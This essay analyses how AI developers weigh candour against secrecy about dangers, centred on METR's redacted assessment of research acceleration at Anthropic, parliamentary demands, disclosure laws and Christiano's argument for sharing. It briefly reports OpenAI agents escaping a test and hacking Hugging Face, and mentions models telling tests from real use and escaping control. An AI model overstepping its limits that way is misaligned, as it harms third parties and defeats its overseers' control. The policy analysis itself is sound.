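Britain's experience with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, shows the harm that official reassurance can do. For years ministers assured the public that British beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people and caused a fatal brain disease.

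The official BSE Inquiry reported in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers had believed the risk was remote and were anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction. But the inquiry judged their campaign of reassurance a mistake. The public felt betrayed in 1996 and lost confidence in what the government said about risk. An AI developer that plays down a danger it believes in would have a weaker excuse than those ministers had.

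Experiments can separate the trust people lose because of the understatement from the trust they lose because of the danger itself, which a single case can't do. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play a repeated game in which they could entrust money to a partner. Trust recovered when the partner behaved badly and then behaved well for several rounds, but it never fully recovered if the partner had also deceived them, even after a promise and an apology.

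Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) studied official communication more directly by showing more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a Covid vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust. These results support candour, though the drop in willingness also confirms the fear behind understatement.

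Neither experiment tests what happens when people catch an AI company understating a danger. Strangers playing for small sums may be more or less forgiving than a government that needs the company's expertise. Participants in the vaccine study reacted to vague statements without later learning that anything had been hidden. A closer test would show everyone the same reassuring statement from a developer, tell a random half that the developer's staff had privately been more worried, and then compare how the two groups responded to a new warning.

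Being exposed for playing down dangers mainly ruins the credibility of a speaker's reassurances. Their alarms should become more convincing, since things must be bad for them to admit it. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a crossing has happened, and believe that Larkfield would never deny a real one. A denial then brings their estimate down to zero. If they learn that Larkfield denies real crossings 60% of the time, and assume that it always issues a denial when there has been no crossing, a denial brings their estimate down only to 13%.

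Larkfield's warnings also lose value if people conclude that it says whatever will produce the reaction it wants. They might suspect it is now exaggerating to get a rule that hurts its competitors. Understatement for the public's good invites this suspicion because it is an attempt to manage how people react. Judging by the trust game, silence and redaction with notice probably do less damage than a false denial, because there is no lie to discover.

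Companies that understate what their AI can do can't assume that nobody will find out. In November 2026, METR said publicly that an Anthropic risk report from August had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

### What a few months can buy

People who favour understatement can accept most of this and still reply that secrets don't have to last forever. In spring 1940 Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could slow neutrons in a reactor and keep a chain reaction going. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, eventually persuaded him to keep the result secret.

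Later that year German scientists measured carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Joliot's results had already been public for a year, so Weart concludes that late secrecy can be far better than none.

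The secrecy also hurt the Allies, because British and French scientists came to regard carbon as an unlikely choice too. Even with the right figure for carbon, Germany might not have built a bomb. When the German armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum, according to David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

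Secrecy can also slow down a rival that has already stolen the secret, because a stolen method is harder to trust than a published one, which anyone can test openly. The British report on the bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it for months. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the information was a trap. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books, adds that Soviet scientists received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from a spy in 1945. They still had to check everything themselves, because they couldn't be sure it was reliable.

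These examples support hiding methods more than hiding that something is possible. Suppose a rival could copy Larkfield's faster research in two months if it read the method, but would need nine months if it knew only that a doubling had happened. Announcing the figure but keeping the method secret delays the rival by seven months compared with publishing everything. If Larkfield also hides the figure, and it leaks after three months, the rival is delayed by another three months. Most of the delay comes from protecting the method, which Larkfield can do while being honest about the result.

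If the rival already had the method and only lacked a reason to hurry, it might copy the result two months after hearing the figure. The only delay available would then be the three months before the leak. OpenAI was in roughly this position in November 2022. It had the models and several chatbot projects, so a vague rumour was enough to make it hurry. Flyorov's discovery was less useful to the Soviet Union, which still needed uranium and laboratories after learning of the American project. A vague claim may therefore help a close competitor a great deal, but it helps less the further behind the competitor is.

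## What the public and lawmakers lose when they are told less

A developer that hides something from its rivals for a few months usually hides it from voters and legislators for just as long. Outsiders could see this happen in November 2026. Anthropic had let METR, an independent evaluator, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but then cut most of the important evidence from METR's report.

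### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models.

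METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. METR's staff did not all agree, and they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

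The main public evidence is a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved on this score before and after October 2025, and different methods gave different results.

| What METR compared | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
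| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

On these numbers alone, Anthropic's pace might have barely increased or almost tripled. METR's overall judgment of "about twice" therefore also drew on evidence that the public can't see.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as the biggest of them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Even when staff work faster, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

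### What Anthropic cut

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, while METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR said it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the supporting evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

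Readers know that material was redacted, which leaves them much better off than silence would. But the redactions cover what legislators most need to know about the coming years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A doubling in the pace of research may be close to the peak if Anthropic will soon run short of something that AI can't supply, such as computing power, but otherwise the pace could double again. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but readers can't see how it reached that view.

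METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore lose more by seeing only a summary than they would if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, because competent readers who saw the evidence might have disagreed with METR.

### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic also publishes periodic reports on the risks from its models. The one it released on 14 August 2026 covered the period up to 15 July, and METR read both the public version and a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

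The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

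The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't a lie. But someone who read only that sentence might well have imagined a speed-up of 1.5, and had no reason to suspect that Anthropic thought a doubling plausible. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported "early signs" of acceleration. Anthropic's sentence was a mild understatement by omission. Fear of speeding up rivals hardly explains the omission, because the missing qualification contained no method a rival could copy, and Anthropic may simply have wanted a shorter sentence.

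It would be unfair to conclude from METR's November headline that Anthropic's August sentence was an understatement. METR's data ran three months later, and the doubling it reported had causes other than AI as well, whereas Anthropic was describing how much AI helped. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which is still less than two. The private wording is better evidence of understatement, because it shows what Anthropic believed when it wrote the public version.

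The gap between 1.97 and 2 is small, but it matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

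Elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic volunteered a good deal that made it look bad. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also revealed that for eleven months, filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not covered some use, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful that the company had disclosed so much alarming information when it didn't have to. He thought better of Anthropic for it, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

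### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

In a letter of 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete METR report, or a reason for each redaction, by 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious. But White would not hand over the full report, saying the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers, and gave no separate reason for each cut. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called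 it a trade-off that Anthropic was continuing to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, a deadline that had not passed as of 5 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies were putting competition before public safety.

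Byrne's second request is harder to refuse than his first. The risk of helping rivals is a good reason not to publish something, but the members of a Commons committee don't build AI. To refuse them on safety grounds, Anthropic would have to argue that the committee might leak. Commons committees can formally demand papers but have little power to punish anyone who refuses, so the outcome depends mostly on what Anthropic is willing to share.

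### Anthropic's case for the redactions

Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access to its internal data. METR called this access unprecedented, and without it the public would have had no independent estimate. If legislators respond to a partial disclosure by demanding the rest, the next developer may decide not to invite an evaluator. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report.

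Anthropic also published the result and withheld the methods, which is roughly in line with the lessons from the history of nuclear secrecy. Figures on which experiments AI speeds up most, or on where the research still gets stuck, could save a rival months. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, made this argument publicly, though he too acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

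Confidential sharing also carries risks. The committee's staff and advisers would probably want to read the report too, and it contains information that competitors would pay a great deal for. Anthropic would find it awkward to refuse American or EU lawmakers after agreeing to share the report with British ones. If ten legislatures received copies and each had a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. A leak that sped up other developers would leave those legislatures with less time to act.

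The pattern of Anthropic's redactions supports its explanation. In October METR published a review of a different part of the August report, on misaligned models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. A company that mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment would have been tempted to do either. However, there was less to cut, because METR based that review only on the internal risk report and had no access to the kind of research data that Anthropic later redacted.

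The defence is weakest when set against Anthropic's own policy positions. White's letter mentions Dario Amodei's call for companies to slow down and his proposals for a law. Anthropic is therefore asking legislators to act on the acceleration while declining to show them most of the evidence for it.

### When a safety reason looks like a commercial one

White gave the commercial reason and the safety reason in one sentence, which may be the most accurate way to put them. A method for faster research is valuable to Anthropic because it would help a competitor. Whichever reason mattered more, the company would have cut the same passages. If a developer worried only about safety and one worried only about profit would each have a 90% chance of making the same redactions, an outsider can't infer from those redactions which kind of developer made them.

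Other behaviour can be more informative. A developer that only fears speeding up its rivals should be fairly willing to show its evidence to people who aren't rivals and can keep a secret, so Byrne's second letter is a useful test. The test is imperfect because a developer might sincerely doubt that MPs can keep secrets. Anthropic's handling of the speed-up figure also fits poorly with pure salesmanship. A company about to sell shares would normally want investors to know that its research has nearly doubled in pace, but in August Anthropic said less than it could have.

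In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A government institute doesn't compete with Anthropic, so fear of accelerating rivals would be a weaker reason to refuse. Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as the time testing takes.

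In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a Foreign Office minister later told an MP, on 3 December, that Britain's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". If Ruberry was writing about the same institute, the minister left out an exception that the MP, who had asked about Anthropic, would probably have wanted to know about. A legislator may not learn that information is missing when a minister gives only the general picture.

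### Thresholds that outsiders can't check

Many safety policies and some laws require extra precautions once a model reaches a threshold. These requirements work only if someone can tell when a model has reached it.

METR's table of estimates shows how difficult that can be. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, has promised extra safeguards once its research pace doubles, and that it has the same data as Anthropic. The main analysis gives a figure of 1.9, so Larkfield doesn't have to add them yet. Another reasonable method gives 2.9, well above the threshold, and a third gives 1.1. Larkfield could honestly choose any of the three, and would naturally prefer one that didn't trigger the safeguards. If it then announces only that it has not reached two, nobody outside the company knows whether its figure is far below two or only three hundredths below.

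Byrne's committee raised this problem before METR's report appeared. In September, it proposed asking Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic whether they should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent safety testing (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

Developers can also get their own evidence wrong. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and thought the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since. It would probably have disagreed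 based on the published evidence alone.

METR could find the miscount because Anthropic had shared further material with it. But the February report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that readers couldn't see. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it didn't examine whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. An outside review can therefore miss an understatement if nobody asks the reviewer to look for one.

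### How long it takes the news to arrive

Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's doubts about the threshold became public on 5 November. That delay of nearly four months would once have been a minor inconvenience, but at twice the old pace, developers make as much progress in that time as they used to make in more than seven months. Legislation takes much longer. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, in June 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027. If a new law took equally long and the pace stayed doubled, developers would make as much progress before it applied as they used to make in about three years.

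In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter appears in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Chairs often ask questions to get an answer on the record, so the letter doesn't prove that she lacked the facts, but it does show that Parliament was still asking which rules applied weeks after the incident.

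Later that month, METR's president made much the same point from the evaluators' side at a US Senate hearing on such incidents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said it was critical for policymakers to have reliable information about what people have observed AI systems doing.

People who follow AI for a living also underestimated its progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The *AI 2027* forecasters had to revise their dates. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave an even chance that before 2029 AI would be good enough that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now thought this likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

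Mowshowitz has little sympathy for anyone who was surprised. He says people inside the laboratories had been warning loudly for some time that their private information was alarming, and in September Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. But he explains why a reasonable person could have doubted them. A chart of public models alone could be read as showing one jump in the spring, followed by progress at the usual rate. The scores of unreleased models made that reading untenable, but outsiders didn't have them.

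Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts without seeing the redacted evidence, so the conclusion alone gave outsiders much of what they had been missing. This supports Anthropic's decision to let METR publish it. It also suggests that a less hedged sentence in August might have changed some minds three months sooner, although people probably trust an evaluator more than a company.

### Relying on one evaluator

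METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR is a capable organisation, and its criticism of the February report shows that it is willing to contradict Anthropic. Mowshowitz says its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. But METR needs companies to keep giving it access, and nobody else can check whether it weighed the hidden evidence well.

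Even a good evaluator will miss some mistakes. If METR had an 80% chance of noticing any serious mistake in a developer's evidence, it would miss one in five. Three equally skilled groups working independently from the same evidence would together miss fewer than one in a hundred. Publishing the evidence is an easy way to recruit such groups, because they don't each need an agreement with the developer.

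Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had argued for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), several weeks before the assessment came out. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own views on the hard scientific questions. They could also more easily tell a tough evaluator from one that a company had chosen for its friendliness.

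Cotra's other reasons concern what the whole field can learn. Social and legal barriers make it hard for companies to share detailed information privately with competitors, so they mostly learn about each other's safety practices from public documents. Independent scientists would also have different incentives, since they could suffer from a catastrophe but would gain less than company staff from going faster. Some of the information that reaches a competitor will make it safer, which directly addresses the fear about rivals. But Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property, and evidence about research speed is especially difficult because it may help a rival go faster without teaching it anything about safety.

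METR has also published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI. In the meantime, it tells readers which of its conclusions depend on hidden evidence, so they at least know when they are taking its word.

Other people also misreported METR's numbers. Linch (2026) wrote in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that METR attributed "almost all" of the acceleration to AI, when METR had guessed about 80% with a good deal of uncertainty. Faisal presented the range from 1.3 to 3, which described the current pace, as a warning about further acceleration. The redactions didn't cause these mistakes, because the correct figures were public. But readers who have only the verdict have nothing else to check a misreported version against.

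### OpenAI publishes its pretraining record

Seventeen days after METR's report, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). The paper showed how its base models' loss on OpenAI's own computer code had fallen over the years. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, which is what it learns to do in pretraining. Developers usually keep this kind of record to themselves.

Outsiders could then do their own calculations. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, when standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. This figure can't be compared with the doubling at Anthropic, because loss and benchmark scores measure different things. But anyone who doubts METR's calculation can repeat it from OpenAI's data, while Anthropic's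 evidence is redacted, so nobody can use it to check the doubling.

OpenAI did not give outsiders the code it used as its test, so they can't reproduce the measurements, and the curve doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI. OpenAI also chose what to publish, and a steeply improving curve is good advertising. The curve may also be an idea hazard, since it shows competitors that much faster progress in pretraining is possible. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of such advances as soon as 2027. Two weeks after the post, nobody could know whether it had made a rival hurry.

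Still, OpenAI evidently thought it could release a record of results without revealing too much about how it got them. Anthropic had shown METR pretraining metrics in confidence, and might be able to publish a similar curve. Perhaps Anthropic's data would reveal more than OpenAI's did, or OpenAI was careless. An outsider would need to see the redacted material to know.

### What the disclosure laws require

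California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. The developer sets the thresholds in that framework. It can make redactions to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law requires something like the notice that METR gave, and allows redactions for both of the reasons in White's letter.

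SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, so it is better suited to catching lies than hedges. Even if the ban covered a claim about research speed, the exemption would probably protect "not yet by a factor of 2", because Anthropic's private best guess was also below two.

California requires large developers to regularly send its emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through the state's open-records law. The legal definition of catastrophic risk covers outcomes such as mass deaths from a weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, so a developer doesn't have to report merely that its research has doubled in speed.

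The RAISE Act will place similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 let developers redact their published safety plans but allowed state officials to request nearly all of the redacted material. Illinois has gone further on verification by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

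The European Union's AI Act relies more on confidential disclosure to officials than on publication. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can demand documents from them while keeping their trade secrets confidential. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate the models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). The law applies most clearly to models on the European market, and less clearly to unreleased models that a company uses only for its own research, which is where the acceleration at Anthropic was happening.

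None of these laws requires a developer to publish how much AI is speeding up its research. The European approach comes closest to what Byrne wants, because officials can examine sensitive evidence without passing it to competitors. Britain has no comparable law, so his committee had to ask for the information.

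## How to weigh speaking openly against holding back

Where the law leaves the choice to developers, they have to decide whether informing outsiders is worth the help it gives rivals. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano made the fullest argument that it usually is. He ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, was testing what language models could do. The team had asked him to explain publicly why he wanted it to share more, and the essay gives his personal view. ARC Evals became METR in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*.

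### Christiano's case for sharing

Christiano wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, their results and frank accounts of what models did well and badly. He accepted that they would sometimes reveal small improvements in the design of agents, programs that let a language model work through a long task step by step. ARC Evals was then publishing far less. Its description of its tests on GPT-4 and Claude left out the transcripts, the design of the agents and any detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses.

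Christiano expected better information to make developers more careful. A company that underrates the harm a stolen model could do, for instance, will guard its models too lightly. Even a cautious company can fail if it wrongly believes that its model can't tell a test from real use. He also thought that governments react to dangerous capabilities, and that clear evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

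He thought rivals would learn less, because people who work with language models already have a good feel for them. The most eager builders were also pushing so hard that they were running short of chips, money and trained scientists, so more enthusiasm would not speed them up much. He also doubted that new techniques depended much on publicity. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. Overall, he made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

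Later events give him some support. When METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, AP (2026) reported it the same day, and a television station in Tallahassee, Florida, carried the story. The station's viewers probably learned more from the figure than Anthropic's closest rivals did. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, began funding new tests for AI agents in November 2023 and reports that several have since helped check frontier models before release. So the tests were useful, but we can't tell from this whether a result ever made a company hold a model back.

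### A day now against a day later

Christiano estimated that the harm was low, partly because he expected faster progress now to mean slower progress later. If companies spend billions on bigger models but only millions on agents, many easy improvements to agents go unmade. Once agents become profitable, investment rises sharply and progress jumps. Christiano compared this situation to dry tinder. Making the easy improvements today speeds up progress a little now but leaves fewer of them for the later rush. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in this way would be offset by a slowdown of about half a day later.

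He also thought that a later day was worth about two early ones. By then, researchers can study failures in systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments take the subject more seriously. Measured in early days, the net cost of one day's acceleration is therefore

1 − (days given back × value of a later day) = 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.

Powerful AI arrives half a day sooner, but the world loses no useful time, because it has traded one early day for half of a later day that is twice as useful.

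Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of the give-back from 0 to 0.9 days. The net cost changes a good deal over that range, and a negative number means that the acceleration does good:

| Days given back | Later day worth the same | Later day worth twice as much | Later day worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |

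If later days are worth twice as much, the net result ranges from losing one day to gaining 0.8 of a day. So the arithmetic can't show whether acceleration does harm unless someone can narrow down how much time is given back later. Christiano didn't rely on the net effect being exactly zero. He thought that speeding up AI in general was harmful by 2023, but much less harmful than many people feared.

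### The valuable days may have arrived

The later days that Christiano had in mind may include December 2026. Mowshowitz writes that, on a naive extrapolation from METR's report, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, though he adds that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. If the most valuable days are already here, a day lost now is worth as much as a day gained later, so losing a day now and getting half a day back later is a net loss of half a day.

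The give-back has probably also shrunk. Christiano noted that it must average zero across everything that drives AI progress, because speeding up all of it by a day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. Neglected areas give time back because they can still expand easily, while areas that already have plenty of funding tend to have a negative give-back. Agents were fairly neglected in 2023 but are now a large business. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in the part of 2026 he covers.

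Speeding up AI now could also speed it up later, instead of being partly offset by a later slowdown. Christiano had heard people argue that progress builds momentum in this way, but he thought that theory and the previous ten years of AI both pointed the other way. AI now does a good deal of AI research, however, so a better model today helps to build the next one sooner. If a day of acceleration now brings another half a day later, the total loss is 1.5 days when all days are worth the same, and the equivalent of 2 present days when later ones are worth double.

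The benefit of sharing may have grown too, because governments are now writing rules for AI. Suppose that in 2023 each day of acceleration did as much harm as losing 0.2 of a day, and that sharing brought 5 to 10 times as much benefit, or 1 to 2 days. If the harm has since risen to 0.9 of a day and the benefit hasn't changed, the benefit is only about 1.1 to 2.2 times the harm. If the harm has risen to 1.5 days, the ratio is about 0.7 to 1.3, and sharing might be a mistake. If the benefit has also doubled, sharing is worthwhile in both cases.

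Whether the benefits of speaking openly have doubled depends on what information is shared. Christiano expected dangerous capabilities to become clearer over time, and for released models they largely have. Outsiders still have difficulty seeing how fast research is moving inside a company, so an honest figure for that pace probably does more good now than another test score.

### What critics can say in reply

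Nobody has measured any of these quantities, as Christiano would admit. If he overestimated the benefits threefold and underestimated the harm threefold, his benefit-to-harm ratio of between 5 and 10 falls to between roughly 0.6 and 1.1. Nearly every consideration in his post also favours sharing, which he acknowledged might look suspicious. He explained that he had supported ARC Evals in the first place because he thought the question was so lopsided, which explains the pattern but doesn't show that he was right.

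Another objection to speaking openly is that some harm is permanent. A developer that keeps quiet today can still speak next month, but it can't take back a published trick for getting dangerous help from a model. This seems to favour waiting when in doubt. Christiano answered such caution by arguing that neither choice is safe by default, because trying to limit public understanding could itself end in catastrophe. Silence can also have permanent effects. For example, if a company guards a model lightly because nobody has grasped what it can do, and a spy copies it, speaking openly later won't undo the theft.

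However, Christiano was writing mostly about AI escaping human control, and much less about people misusing it. Waiting makes most sense for details that would help somebody build a weapon, and less for a figure such as research speed, where each month of delay leaves governments less time to prepare.

Governments might also respond to the information by racing, though Christiano seems to assume they would mostly become more careful. Suppose a cautious response would do 10 units of good and a decision to race would do 20 units of harm. Informing the government then helps on average only if caution is more than twice as likely as racing. The reactions in 2026 were too mixed to give much confidence about those odds. But an official's response depends heavily on what they believe about rivals, and a speaker can address those beliefs, so the risk of racing is partly an objection to announcing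 capabilities without saying anything else.

### Would anyone advise an open developer to go silent?

People often find it easier to picture the harm of a change than the harm of leaving things alone. In *The Reversal Test*, which is about safe ways to raise human intelligence, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to catch this bias. People who think that raising intelligence would do more harm than good usually think the same about lowering it, so they must believe that the current level is about the best. Very few levels can be the best, so Bostrom and Ord think these people owe an explanation. If they can't give one, we have reason to suspect that they simply prefer what they are used to.

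The same test works for disclosure. Suppose an adviser tells Larkfield, the invented developer, not to publish its research speed. Would the adviser also tell a developer to stop publishing this figure if it had done so every quarter for years? If not, the adviser needs to explain why both companies already happen to be doing the right thing.

Bostrom and Ord accept that changing course can itself do harm. A developer that suddenly stopped publishing would reveal that something had happened, so an adviser could consistently recommend neither starting nor stopping publication. They also accept that a small possible gain may not justify a large possible loss, which applies to releasing information that nobody can take back.

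Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test for cases where the difficulty of making a change could be a reason against it. They imagine a poison in the water supply that dulls everyone's mind, and a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the effect. Years later the poison disappears, and people are about to become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back, which suggests that the treatment would have been a good idea even if there had never been any poison.

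In a similar case involving AI, developers might keep their best models to themselves for a year, so that the public learns less from using AI. A law then makes them publish their research speed to compensate. Later, they go back to releasing models promptly. If people would still want the figures at that point, they were probably worth publishing before the developers became secretive.

The test gives a different result for training methods. Many people who want Larkfield to keep its methods private would readily advise a more open developer to stop publishing its own, so the test doesn't reveal any bias in their view. It also doesn't settle what Larkfield should do about a particular piece of information.

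### Four questions to ask before publishing

Without some procedure, people can reach the same conclusion from opposite premises. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2 on the grounds that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a similar model, he said that such models did carry dangers, and that this was a reason for openness. The story comes from Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, who set out the factors that determine whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse, but a simpler version also works for rivals:

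1. Who would learn something new?
2. What could they do with it?
3. Would they learn it soon anyway?
4. Who needs it to protect other people?

The first two questions belong together because knowledge is useful only to someone who can apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe say the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. A well-funded company a year behind the leaders could gain a lot from Larkfield's method. A leading laboratory may gain little because it is about to find the same thing, as may a hobbyist who has no computers to run it on.

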